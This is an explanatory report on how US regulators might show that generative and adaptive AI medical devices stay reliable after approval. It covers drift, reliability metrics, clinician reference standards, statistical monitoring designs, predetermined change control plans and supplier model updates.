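# Can regulators show that an adaptive AI model stays reliable after deployment?

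## How medical AI is approved and why a generative model can change afterwards

Regulatory science is the development of tools, standards and methods for judging whether a regulated product is safe, effective and of good quality. Examples include trial designs and laboratory tests for the purity of a vaccine. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on such methods to decide which medical products, including some software, companies may sell. By September 2026 the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive.

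Much of the evidence behind approval decisions describes a product at one moment, before it goes on sale. This works tolerably well for a product that doesn't change. It is poorly suited to generative AI, which produces text, images or actions, because the product a patient uses a year after authorisation may behave differently from the one the agency examined.

### How a device reaches the market

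Under US law, whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use, meaning the general purpose its maker gives it. Software meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is a device, but software that drafts insurance paperwork is not. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for outside advisers, also describes low-risk tools, such as simple health reminders, that may meet the definition but for which the agency chooses not to enforce its device rules.

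The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most of the lowest-risk devices can be sold without prior review. For a device of low to moderate risk, the maker usually files a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), which compares it with a similar device already legally on the market. If there is no similar device, the maker files a De Novo request. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. On every route, the agency looks for a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

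An older FDA clearance letter, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, lists the main duties that come with authorisation: the maker must register the device, label it properly, report harmful events and run a quality system for its manufacture. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the quality rules require a maker to verify a product again after release only when its design changes. A drop in performance without a design change does not trigger that check, and this gap matters for AI.

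### Why regulators judge the finished device

Most makers of generative devices start from a foundation model, a general-purpose model that often comes from another company. In an example from the FDA's 2024 briefing, one foundation model could underlie both a tool that identifies tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. The foundation model has no medical purpose of its own, so it generally does not meet the legal definition of a device, but the products built on it may. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

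The device maker adds several layers between the foundation model and the patient. Prompts give the model standing instructions. Retrieval searches for documents, such as treatment guidelines, and adds them to the model's input. Guardrails block or rewrite certain outputs. Because all of these affect performance, the law firm WSGR concludes that benchmark results for the foundation model alone are unlikely to show that a device is competent. A model with excellent scores on medical exam questions can still produce a wrong dose if the retrieval step supplies an outdated table. Strict guardrails may also make a mediocre model good enough for a narrow job.

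Under long-standing FDA guidance on off-the-shelf software, a device maker that buys in a component gives up control of its life cycle but "still bears the responsibility for the continued safe and effective performance" of the device. This is difficult for makers of generative products, because they are responsible for a model they did not train and often cannot inspect. The 2024 briefing acknowledges that they may struggle to learn how a supplier built its model or what data went into it. The agency has since suggested a voluntary master file, in which a model's developer would give the FDA confidential information for device makers to cite. The file would not authorise the model for any use.

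### Why one round of testing settles so little

Open-ended inputs are the most obvious obstacle to testing. A risk calculator with ten yes-or-no questions accepts 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different inputs, and a tester can run every one. A twenty-word free-text message drawn from a vocabulary of only 1,000 words has 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ possible forms. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the cases in any test set. Evaluators of medical software have traditionally tested a representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency acknowledging that the range may now be too large for this to be practical.

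Before launch, nobody has a random sample of the messages that users will send. This is perhaps a bigger problem than the range of possible messages, because a random sample of a thousand real messages would give a decent estimate of the average error rate however wide the range is. But a sample of that size can easily miss a rare and dangerous message.

A language model's outputs also vary because it generates text by drawing each next word from a set of probabilities. The same question can produce different wording, and sometimes different advice. Suppose a device gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in every fifty attempts. A tester who asks the question once has a 98% chance of missing the fault, and one who asks ten times still has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰). Free text also has no answer key, so somebody has to judge whether each reply was acceptable.

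A single generative device may also perform many subtasks. A symptom chatbot has to gather a history, notice what is missing, weigh the possibilities, perhaps calculate a dose, and explain the result to a worried person. If each of five steps goes right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five go right only 86% of the time. A chat that begins with general information can also become more directive turn by turn, a difficulty that Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) highlights from the FDA's discussion.

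Any test result can go out of date when a product uses parts supplied by others. A maker can test the whole product carefully in March and find in April that its supplier has changed the largest component.

### Locked and adaptive models

An adaptive model keeps changing while in use, whereas a locked model stays fixed until someone deliberately changes it. The FDA also calls adaptive models "unlocked" or describes them as using continual machine learning. As of November 2024, the agency had not authorised any unlocked AI devices.

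A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that its developers set through training, and these ordinarily stay fixed once the model is in service. Many people assume that chatbots are adaptive and retrain themselves on each conversation, but a deployed model usually processes the user's message as text, together with its instructions, without changing its parameters. Some products keep notes about a user and insert them into later conversations, which looks like learning, though only the stored text has changed. Companies may also collect conversations and train a later model on them, but they release that model separately.

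The typical generative device is therefore a locked model inside a product with many parts that can change. The label "locked" can mislead. A locked model can still answer the same question differently because its outputs are sampled randomly, and a device with a memory feature may treat a patient differently on the hundredth day than on the first, even though its parameters haven't changed. Such a device is at least partly adaptive when judged as a whole.

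### Changes that someone makes

Suppose a small company sells a chat tool for people with heart failure, who message it between clinic visits about their weight, swelling and tablets. The small company rents the tool's foundation model from a larger company.

The most obvious source of change is the maker's own update. For example, the company might train the tool further to handle messages in Spanish, and the new version might be slower to flag sudden weight gain in English messages. The company would know exactly what it did and when, and could have tested for the side effect before release.

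A change is harder to handle when a supplier replaces the foundation model behind a device. For example, the supplier might retire the version that the device company tested and send the company's requests to a successor that writes more warmly and reassures patients who should be calling a doctor. The company is responsible for the device but didn't make the change, and may learn of it late.

Staff can also edit the layers in between. An employee adds a line to the prompt asking for replies of under sixty words, and the shorter replies leave out the warning about dizziness. A colleague replaces a document in the retrieval library. Another loosens a guardrail because it was blocking harmless questions about salt. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) also lists the user interface and the orchestration logic (the code that determines which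 component runs when) as parts that can change. Such edits are worrying because they take minutes and hardly feel like redesigning a medical device.

Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is weighing a range of controls for changes of this type. The lightest would require the maker only to document the change in its quality system, and the strictest would require the maker to get authorisation first. A predetermined change control plan falls between the two. The FDA authorises this plan in advance, and it lists the changes the maker may make without a new submission.

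### Changes that nobody makes

The other sources of change don't alter the device itself. The patient population can change suddenly. If a chain of clinics in a retirement region adopts the heart-failure tool, its users will be older, have more illnesses and take more medicines. Medicine changes as well. If a cardiology society revises its guideline on which drug to try first, an answer can become wrong overnight. User habits shift more slowly. Patients may learn that three-word messages get a reply and stop describing their symptoms, while nurses who read every reply in the first month may no longer do so by the sixth.

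The common name for such movement is drift, and writers use it loosely. The FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) treats data drift, concept drift and model drift as alternative names for one thing. It is useful to keep them apart, and a formula shows how. Let *x* be a kind of input and P(*x*) the share of all inputs that are of that kind. The device's overall error rate is then

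error rate = Σ P(*x*) × P(output is wrong | *x*)

where the sum runs over all kinds of input.

Data drift is a change in P(*x*), the mix of inputs. Suppose the heart-failure tool gives a wrong reply to 2% of messages from patients under 75 and 8% of messages from older patients. If one user in five is 75 or older, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 8% = 3.2%. If that share grows to half, the overall rate rises to 5%, even though the rate within each group has not changed.

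Concept drift is a change in which outputs count as correct for a given input. The revised guideline is an example, because it changes whether the same reply to the same message is correct. Model drift, as used here, is a change in the output itself for a given input. It usually results from someone's action, such as the supplier's swap, even if the device maker sees only an unexplained shift in the replies.

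The nurses who stopped checking fit none of these. The tool's error rate has not changed, but more of its errors now reach patients, which a test of the tool alone would miss. According to WSGR, the FDA recognises that for some intended uses it may be right to measure how the human and the AI perform as a team.

For a regulator, the main difference between the two kinds of change is that a deliberate change has a known date, so a rule can require a test before it takes effect. Drift in patients, practice or habits happens without anyone deciding on it or setting a date, so somebody has to look for it.

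### What the FDA has put forward so far

The FDA was considering AI that can change well before generative models reached medicine. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) traces this work to a 2019 discussion paper and a 2021 action plan, with the main guidance documents following years later. In the meantime, the agency set policy by precedent, and the first change control plans appeared in 2020, before Congress had authorised them.

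The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, devoted its first meeting, on 20 and 21 November 2024, to generative AI. Aldo Badano, who directed an FDA division concerned with diagnostics and software reliability, described the problems for regulatory science. Craven (2024), in *Generative AI*, reports that these included foundation models that come from outside the device company, oversight of adaptive systems, hallucinations (false content that can look authentic) and real-world performance. Badano said that many of these problems exist in other technologies but that AI makes them worse. Committee members asked for a metric that would show whether a model stays accurate without drift, and for a central database where users could report errors. They did not agree on who should be accountable after launch, and some doubted that the FDA should be involved at all.

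On 30 September 2025 the agency followed up with a request for public comment on measuring AI devices in real-world use. It observed there that many AI devices undergo mainly retrospective testing or static benchmarks, and that these can establish a baseline but are not designed to predict behaviour in a changing clinical setting. Its questions covered:

- performance metrics
- evaluation methods and infrastructure
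- data sources
- the triggers for closer investigation and the response to them
- the effect of users on performance
- practical barriers and incentives

The agency was particularly interested in methods already used at scale in clinics, which suggests that it was still finding out what hospitals and manufacturers do. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

The fullest statement is the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper containing 26 questions, published on 18 August 2026. It is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect in future submissions. The FDA also left open whether the approaches it discusses fall within its existing legal powers. Lenz thinks that the premarket ideas fit within current processes but that the postmarket ones may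 need new authority, which would leave monitoring after sale with the weakest legal basis. Comments were due by 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 were submitted.

Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised a generative device. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had not. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services, points to an UpDoc product, cleared in December 2025, that contains a function based on a language model. They may be using different definitions. The FDA's 2024 briefing counts a device as generative only if generative methods are integral to its output or functionality, and Innolitics describes the UpDoc product as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol.

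The August paper contains a grid for judging risk. One axis is what a function does, in four steps: it gives non-directive information, directs the user towards an action, takes action under a clinician's supervision, or acts autonomously. The other is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. According to Innolitics, the agency ranks advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash low and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain high, even though the software only supplies information. It ranks a system that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself. Risk also depends on the audience, since patients are often less able than clinicians to notice a bad answer.

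The required evidence, including monitoring after sale, would grow with a device's position on the grid. Covington notes that the agency has not described how much scrutiny each region would bring, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. A further difficulty is that a device can move on the grid after authorisation, because editing one prompt may be enough to turn general information into a direct instruction.

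The FDA describes three options for supervising devices after sale, which WSGR sets out in the most detail. Under periodic device benchmarking, which the FDA also calls re-benchmarking, the maker would repeat tests against predefined thresholds on a schedule and after events such as a change of the underlying model. Under sample-based clinician review, qualified and independent clinicians would assess samples of real inputs and outputs against set criteria. Performance degradation monitoring would use predefined analyses and thresholds to look for drift in the patients, the data or the model's components. The FDA also asks whether AI systems could do some of this supervision, and whether stronger monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before sale.

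## What a regulator would have to show

Each of the FDA's three options for supervising a device after sale compares its current performance with some standard. Someone first has to write down what the device should still be doing. "Still reliable" is too vague to test, because a maker could read almost any results as a pass.

Suppose a company sells a tool that answers adults' questions about their prescribed medicines, with advice on doses, missed tablets and combinations to avoid. At authorisation, 2% of its replies contained a serious error, meaning advice that could injure a patient who followed it. The regulator set a ceiling of 3%. A year later, the company has rewritten the tool's prompt twice, and the regulator wants to know whether the serious error rate is still under 3%.

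### The parts of the claim

A testable claim about the tool has eight parts:

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 4.1, including its model, prompts, retrieval library, guardrails and hosting |
| Use | Answering patients' questions about medicines they already take |
| Population | Adults who use the tool at home |
| Error | Advice that could injure a patient who followed it |
| Baseline | 2% of replies at authorisation |
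| Margin | One percentage point, which gives the 3% ceiling |
| Period | January to March 2027 |
| Confidence | 95% |

If the claim leaves a part unspecified, the maker can fill it in after seeing the results. Several parts are also harder to specify than they look.

A regulator would have to show which version of a model the maker tested, and a test record that gives only the model's name doesn't identify it. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) sent 70 requests repeatedly to 14 commercial deployments, each a model reached through a particular supplier's service. Each request asked the model to label whether a device's documents met a requirement and to quote its evidence. Across repeats, Claude Haiku 4.5 cited different passages on 11 requests through its developer's own service, but on only one through Amazon's. Gemini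 3.8 Flash gave stable labels all day, then changed one or two of them the next day under the same model name.

The definition of an error can change the result even more. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on the records of 277 English patients, a sample deliberately weighted towards risky cases. The model looked for medication problems and proposed remedies, and an expert clinician marked the results. In 4.3% of cases, the model was wrong about whether the patient had any problem needing action. But in 53%, it failed to give a fully correct account of the problems and the remedy. The team also graded each failure by the harm it would cause if someone acted on it without review. Roughly 8% of the failures would have caused moderate or severe harm, or about one such failure for every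 twenty patients. A company could honestly report any of these figures as its error rate.

The baseline is an estimate too. If reviewers found 20 serious errors in 1,000 replies before authorisation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%, so the tool may have been over the ceiling from the start. The baseline also has to stay fixed. If the regulator compared each release only with the one before, and allowed the error rate to rise by one percentage point each time, it could climb from 2% to 5% in three updates without any of them failing.

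Statistics can't determine how large the margin should be. For a tool that sends a million replies a month, a margin of one percentage point would allow 10,000 more serious errors each month. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a framework written mostly by Google employees, that clinical and development teams should set thresholds according to the risk of each application, with no universal cutoff. The FDA's discussion paper gives little help with setting them. Lenz objects that it doesn't explain how makers should derive their acceptance criteria, and thinks this question should have come before any discussion of how to assess risk.

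### Five meanings of "reliable"

The 2% figure is an average, and two tools with the same average can behave very differently. One might give dangerous advice on the same 2% of questions every time. Another might give dangerous advice on every question, but only on 2% of attempts. Testers could find the first tool's bad questions, and the company could block them, but that wouldn't work for the second tool because any question could sometimes get a dangerous answer.

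Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a way to measure this difference. They run each task several times, record the share of successes *p*, and calculate

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

which they then average over all tasks. The score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first tool above scores 1 and the second about 0.92, though both are 98% accurate. A tool that was wrong every time would also score 1, so consistency is only worth having alongside accuracy.

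Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on web research and customer service tasks. The newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall, as measured by a score that combines consistency with two other measures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Suzuki's test, from October 2026, included newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Twelve of the 14 deployments changed at least one label over ten identical runs. Opus 5.5, run through its developer's service, changed its label on 11 of the 70 requests within a single day and changed the passages it cited on 23. Suzuki also ran an open model on a dedicated machine, using software that stops other users' traffic from affecting the calculation, and all 700 outputs were identical across runs. Suzuki works for the company that built this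 system, and the task was paperwork, not clinical advice. Still, the result suggests that makers who control their own servers can remove this kind of variation, though the model would then repeat the same mistakes every time.

Medical studies also find that a more consistent model is not always more accurate. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, researchers asked models four times for a treatment recommendation in each of 107 cases of liver, pancreatic or biliary cancer. Gemini 3 Pro was the most consistent. Its answer differed from its first in 12.8% of repeats, and it agreed with the hospital's specialist team in 67.3% of cases. GPT-4o's answer differed in 30.2% of repeats, but it agreed with the team in 72.9% of cases. The difference in agreement is only six cases, which is too few to conclude that GPT-4o gives better advice,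 but the more consistent model was not more accurate by this measure.

A pass-or-fail score can hide inconsistency. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two small open models place orders for tests and medicines in a simulated record system, repeating each task five times under identical conditions. At the setting that allowed more randomness, the larger model placed orders in 43 tasks, and its orders varied between runs in all 43. In 28 of them, the variation involved a coded value, a dose or the substance to be tested. Even so, the benchmark recorded a fail on every run for 22 of the 43. Both models are far weaker than current commercial ones, so the rates don't carry over to them.

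Some variation is harmless. *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions* counts repeated answers as consistent if they would leave a patient with the same understanding, even if the wording differs. This seems the right test for the medication tool, because "Skip the missed tablet" and "don't double up, just take the next one on time" are the same advice.

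The third sense of reliability, after average accuracy and consistency, is robustness to changes in the input that leave its meaning the same. For example, one patient might write "Is it safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and another "on warfarin, bad back, ibuprofen ok??" Rabanser and colleagues compared accuracy on original and reworded instructions. Most models handled broken tools and error messages well, but some did noticeably worse after rewording. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper groups rewording, repeated runs, the order of inputs and long conversations into a single benchmark element.

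A regulator would have to show separately that the model behaves safely in rare, dangerous cases, because these cases barely affect an average. Suppose one message in 500 describes an overdose, and the tool handles all of them correctly until an update makes it mishandle half. The overall rate of serious errors rises from 2% to 2.1%, still well under the ceiling. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall score and treat any deterioration in it separately. The FDA's proposed test of emergency recognition would count false alarms as well as missed emergencies, because a tool that sends everyone to hospital also does harm.

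The last sense is equal performance across patient groups. In the NHS study, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.83 for patients on at most four medicines and 0.65 for those on fifteen or more, so the model did worst for the patients who most need a medication review. The team also added a line to each record stating that the patient was White, Asian or Black, and scores on a separate, automated scale stayed at about 0.47 whichever group was stated. This suggests that the label itself has little effect on the model's performance, but it doesn't test whether the model does worse on the real records of some groups, which may be less complete.

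### Who decides which answers are right

The reference standard is the judgement or outcome used to determine whether a reply from the medication tool contained a serious error. For open-ended outputs, the FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". The agency leaves open whether those clinicians should be generalists or specialists, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Patient outcomes are another possible standard.

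A panel is the most practical choice for routine checks, but physicians often disagree about a model's replies. The best evidence comes from HealthBench, a large set of health conversations that OpenAI published with physicians' grades. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a written criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, even though most cases had only two graders, and in 25.8% of cases where the criterion was about emergency referrals.

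Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades, so a few unusually harsh or lenient graders don't explain most of the disagreement. Most of the variation, 81.8%, came from neither the physician nor the criterion. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Giving reviewers the patient's full record should therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

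Disagreement on this scale is worrying when the error rate being measured is only 2% or 3%. Physicians may agree more readily about serious medication errors than about HealthBench's broader criteria, and Borgohain and Mariathas found that most splits concerned borderline replies. But if reviewers miss a fifth of the serious errors and wrongly flag 1% of sound replies, a tool with a true rate of 2% will appear to have a rate of 2.6%. A stricter panel in the second year could push the apparent rate over the ceiling even if the tool hasn't changed. The panel's instructions and methods therefore need to stay the same as at baseline.

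Reviewers should also ideally judge each case before they see the tool's answer. The clinician in the NHS study saw the model's output first and agreed with it in 95.7% of cases on whether there was a problem. Normand and colleagues calculated that two runs of the model on the same case would agree only 87.8% of the time. They treat the gap as the minimum effect of anchoring, the pull of an answer one has already seen. This probably overstates what they can prove, because a gap can arise without anchoring. If a model flags a patient in nine runs out of ten, two runs will agree 82% of the time, but each run has a 90% chance of matching an unbiased clinician who would always flag that patient. Anchoring is still plausible, and with a single reviewer the study had no independent check on it.

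The median clinician is a more forgiving standard because it allows for the mistakes competent doctors make. The regulator would need clinicians to answer the same questions as the tool, so that reviewers can score both. A 3% ceiling on serious errors would be demanding if the median clinician made them in 4% of replies, but lax if the rate were 1%. The result also depends on which clinicians take part. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) found that physicians' ratings of preventive measures varied more than the models' did in all four scenarios, with median standard deviations of 0.77 to 1.39 for physicians and 0.40 to 0.55 for models.

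Patient outcomes are closest to what regulators care about, but they respond weakly to the quality of advice, because many patients recover after bad advice and some deteriorate after good advice. Normand and colleagues describe a trial in Nairobi that covered 39,849 clinic visits. Clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without one, but the difference in how patients said they fared was modest and not statistically significant. If a trial of that size didn't detect a benefit in outcomes, a regulator is unlikely to detect a one-point rise in the medication tool's errors from patient outcomes.

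### Proof of harm or proof of reliability

After fixing the claim and the reference standard, the regulator has to decide what to assume when the evidence is thin. A hypothesis test starts from an assumption, the null hypothesis (H₀), and rejects it in favour of an alternative (H₁) only if the data would be very unlikely were H₀ true. Let *p* be the medication tool's true rate of serious errors during the period.

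An alarm system assumes that the tool is fine and looks for proof of harm:

H₀: *p* ≤ 3%

H₁: *p* > 3%

A demonstration assumes that the tool has degraded to the ceiling or beyond, and demands evidence against that:

H₀: *p* ≥ 3%

H₁: *p* < 3%

Proposals for monitoring often presume that a model is still reliable unless the data contradict this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to predictive models, such as risk scores, and leaves generative ones aside. Its null hypothesis is that performance has fallen by no more than a margin τ. In the paper's notation, with *M*₀ for performance at the start and *M*₁ for performance now, the alarm tests H₀: *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ τ against H₁: *M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ. To show that the model is still reliable, a regulator would have to reverse the hypotheses,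 testing H₀: *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≥ τ against H₁: *M*₀ − *M*₁ < τ. Drug trials use this reversed form, called non-inferiority testing, to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one.

The choice matters most when the sample is small. Suppose reviewers check 50 of the tool's replies and find one serious error. The observed rate is 2%, the same as at authorisation, but the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 9% (the lower and upper 95% confidence limits, each taken separately). The result therefore doesn't trigger the alarm, which requires a lower limit above 3%, or demonstrate reliability, which requires an upper limit below 3%.

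The alarm would probably also stay silent if the tool had got much worse. With a sample of 50 replies and a 5% limit on false alarms, reviewers would have to find at least five serious errors to trigger it. If the true rate of serious errors had tripled to 6%, they would find that many in only about 18% of samples.

A larger sample lets the two tests give more informative answers:

| Replies checked | Serious errors found | Alarm | Demonstration |
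|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 (2%) | Silent | Fails |
| 2,000 | 40 (2%) | Silent | Succeeds |
| 2,000 | 55 (2.75%) | Silent | Fails |
| 2,000 | 80 (4%) | Sounds | Fails |

The alarm does not go off in three of the four rows, but the evidence shows that the tool is under the ceiling in only one of them. Bellibatlu and colleagues write of their own small samples that "a non-significant result is not evidence of similarity". In Suzuki's example, some deployments changed no labels in 70 requests, but the true share of requests with a changed label could still be as high as 4.2%. By the same arithmetic, 70 medication replies without a serious error would not show that the tool's serious error rate was under 3%.

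The two tests also protect different people. With the usual 5% limit, an alarm has at most a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a sound tool, but its chance of missing a dangerous one has no set limit unless the designers choose a sample size that limits it. A demonstration gives a tool at or above the ceiling at most a 5% chance of passing, but the maker of a sound tool bears the risk that it fails for lack of data. A company with a sound tool therefore has a reason to check more replies under a demonstration, whereas a company subject to an alarm can make one less likely by checking fewer.

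Reliability is harder to demonstrate when the regulator wants proof of all five senses of it. A sound tool with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 59% chance of passing them all. The regulator could ask for larger samples, or require a demonstration only for the most dangerous errors and rely on alarms for the rest.

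## Controlling updates to an approved model

When a maker changes a medical device enough to affect its safety, US rules normally require a new submission to the FDA before the maker can sell the changed version. This works for a hip implant, whose design may stay the same for a decade, but much less well for the medication tool, whose maker may want to edit a prompt every week and whose supplier may replace the underlying model twice a year. The FDA's main answer is the predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews once, as part of an ordinary submission.

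### What goes into a change control plan

The legal basis is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. Without a plan, a maker has to file a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the maker of a device with premarket approval has to file a supplement. Section 515C removes that requirement for changes consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared, provided the device keeps its intended use.

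The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write such a plan for an AI device. The agency replaced it in August 2025 with a new edition that keeps the plan's three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

Suppose the maker of the medication tool wants to train it further, twice a year, on new examples of dangerous drug combinations. The description must name this change, explain the reason for it, and specify how it should affect performance. It must also state how often updates will come, whether software or a person will apply them, and whether every user will get the same version. The 2024 edition recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify, so "improve the model" would be too vague. Retraining on more data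 of the same kind is suitable, as is adding support for a new make of scanner. Changing the patients or conditions the device is sold for usually isn't, because the FDA would find it hard to judge in advance.

The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of the update. Developers must have no access to the test data, so that they cannot tune the model to it. The maker sets acceptance criteria beforehand and compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. If a version misses the criteria, the maker records the failure and does not release it. The maker may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if a server crashed during the test, but a maker could also explain away a real failure to get a second chance at passing by luck.

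In the impact assessment, the maker compares the device with and without each change, sets out the benefits and risks, and explains how the tests address those risks. The maker also has to consider how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. For the medication tool, the extra training might make replies more cautious. If the plan also allowed a stricter guardrail, the two changes together could make the tool refuse to answer patients' ordinary questions.

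Even an improvement can fall outside the plan. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. The maker retrains it and finds that the new version can also predict instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

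A maker that makes a significant change outside its plan, or skips a step in the protocol, will probably need a new submission too. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), lawyers who summarised the current edition, stress that a plan covers a change only if the maker carries it out exactly as specified. Selling a device that departs from its plan generally breaks federal law, and the FDA can seize the product or seek an injunction.

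*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update made this way. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, and the FDA authorised a plan for updates along with the original device. The updated version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients that it classifies correctly) as the original. The maker also had to show that the updated version did not perform materially worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients. The protocol kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets.

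### Few devices have a plan

Predetermined change control plans are still rare. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 72% of the 43 publicly disclosed all four elements Dabek's team looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a scheme for notifying users. The team could not identify what deters other makers, since companies with little FDA experience and companies with a lot had both obtained plans.

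Most AI medical devices are for radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that 34 of 870 devices had such plans by April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of those 34 in 2025. Most of the planned changes were retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, or optimisation of the algorithm. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain both, but outsiders can't check because the plans are confidential.

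These changes are much narrower than a new foundation model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes a tension between plans, which permit changes that the maker has defined in advance, and generative systems, which may change in ways that nobody can fully specify. One solution is for a plan to set strict tests but define the permitted changes more loosely. The FDA's guidance leaves some room for this, since it accepts that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. The Innolitics article favours this approach, and its author once described a plan to the FDA's advisers as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". A plan for the medication tool could then allow any edit to the prompt, provided that the whole tool passed the tests again. This would work only if the tests could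 catch side effects that nobody anticipated when writing them.

A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a submission. The maker first judges which changes are too minor to need one and documents them in its own quality records, so the FDA may never hear of a quick edit to a prompt. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks which changes should stay within those records.

### When the supplier changes the model

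A change control plan depends on the maker deciding when a change happens, but if the medication tool runs on a rented foundation model, the supplier decides. The FDA has asked for comments on how makers should detect and respond to a supplier's updates, and Covington notes that the agency mentions both contracts and technical controls.

The simplest control is to stay on one version. Many suppliers offer dated releases of a model, and the maker's software can request the release the maker tested instead of the newest one. This prevents most unexpected changes until the supplier withdraws the release. But the supplier can still change the software and hardware that run the model, which may be why one of the models in Suzuki's test changed its labels overnight under the same name. A maker can avoid both problems by running a downloadable model on its own machines, but it has to find a model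 that is good enough and pay for the machines.

Suppliers eventually retire old releases. A notice clause in the contract gives the device maker time to prepare, and how much notice it needs depends on the work required. If retesting takes six weeks and a new FDA submission takes five months, thirty days' notice would leave the maker to choose between an untested model and no product. Hall Render advises companies to check their contracts for version control, notification of updates, audit rights and contingency plans. A small device company may have trouble getting such terms from a supplier with thousands of customers.

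Even with good notice of an update, the device maker may know little about the new model. The voluntary master file that the FDA has suggested could help. It might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its guardrails, and its results on health benchmarks and for different patient groups. It might also include commitments to give notice of updates. FDA reviewers could read the file without the device maker seeing it, and one file could serve many devices, which would save repeated work.

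The file's commitments on notice are probably its most useful part for controlling updates. The rest describes a particular model, so the developer would have to revise it with every release. A maker also can't design tests around the weaknesses the file describes, because it isn't allowed to read the file. Developers may not take part at all. According to Innolitics, the FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful.

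A maker can also watch for changes itself. In October 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether it would be enough to rerun a fixed performance test every night to catch a cloud supplier changing a model without warning. The FDA now asks the whole industry about supplier changes in Question 24 of its discussion paper.

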